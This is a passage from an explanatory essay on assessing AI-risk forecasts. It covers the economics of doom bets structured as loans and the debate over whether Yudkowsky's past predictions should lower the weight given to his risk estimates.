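Let *A* be the payment now, *B* the repayment after *T* years, *r* the yearly interest rate above inflation and *p* the probability of disaster. The bet is fair if

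(1 − *p*) × *B* = *A* × (1 + *r*)^*T*.

At an interest rate of 2 per cent, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, and the bet is even if *p* is about 35 per cent. It favours Yudkowsky if *p* is higher and Caplan if *p* is lower. But at 5.5 per cent, $100 grows to about $200, so someone who saw no danger at all could accept Yudkowsky's side as an ordinary loan.

Interest rates therefore make such bets a poor measure of small risks. Over ten years, a 50 per cent chance of disaster justifies paying about 7 percentage points of extra interest a year. A 10 per cent chance justifies about 1 point, and a 1 per cent chance only a tenth of a point, which is less than the difference between many banks' rates. A market in these loans might distinguish Jurkovic's 50 per cent from a negligible risk, but not a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk.

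The lender also has to trust the borrower. A borrower who expects everyone to die has little reason to save for the repayment, so the lender may want her to set money aside as security. But if she has to lock up $200 to receive $100, she has less to spend before the disaster than if she had never made the bet. And if the AI leaves people alive but powerless, the lender and borrower may disagree about whether the world has ended, or the money may be worthless.

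Unlike most p(doom) figures, these bets require people to state their terms publicly. They are less suited to the longest forecasts, because few people want to wait fifty years to be paid.

### Personal track records

People often judge AI forecasters by their past predictions. In 2022 a critic argued in an essay that Yudkowsky's record was a reason not to give his risk estimates unusual weight. The critic had read old papers and mailing lists and thought that Yudkowsky had made some dramatic and overconfident prediction about technology at each stage. As a young man, he had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within about a decade. That forecast has in effect been settled, since people are still here, and it is one of the few forecasts of doom that survival clearly counts against.

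Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had helped to invent the arguments about AI risk when almost nobody else took them seriously. People who never make bold claims have no embarrassing record, so comparing mistakes favors them. One defender thought a mixed record comes with working on something new, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to examine, not which probability to adopt.

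The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but considered that separate from whether his probabilities were accurate. The first person to take an idea seriously may have believed it before there was enough evidence, and may later be too attached to it. The critic also argued that most people in the field already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was nearer 5 or 99 per cent, a question on which accuracy matters more than originality.

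The defender who had said that new work inevitably brings a mixed record also asked what the figures mean. Some people state the probability they reach from their own arguments, while others first adjust it towards the opinions of everyone they respect. The second group will usually look more moderate and may score better. But if everyone adjusts, people defer to others who are deferring to them, and nobody contributes new information.

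The critic had called the examples cherry-picked, and later admitted that the essay should have explained how they were chosen and had not supported its conclusion well enough. This is a serious weakness, because five examples are enough for a damaging essay about someone who got 90 per cent of 50 predictions right, or an admiring one about someone who got only 10 per cent right.

A fair assessment would include every prediction a person made in some period, with its probability. Yudkowsky makes this difficult by preferring "maybe" and "probably" to made-up percentages, so readers have to guess how confident he was before they can judge how wrong he was. Even with clear figures, a few large predictions over twenty years would be too few to show whether events he calls 95 per cent likely happen 95 per cent of the time. They can still reveal a tendency, and repeated failed predictions of early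 disaster are a reason to lower his later estimates somewhat.
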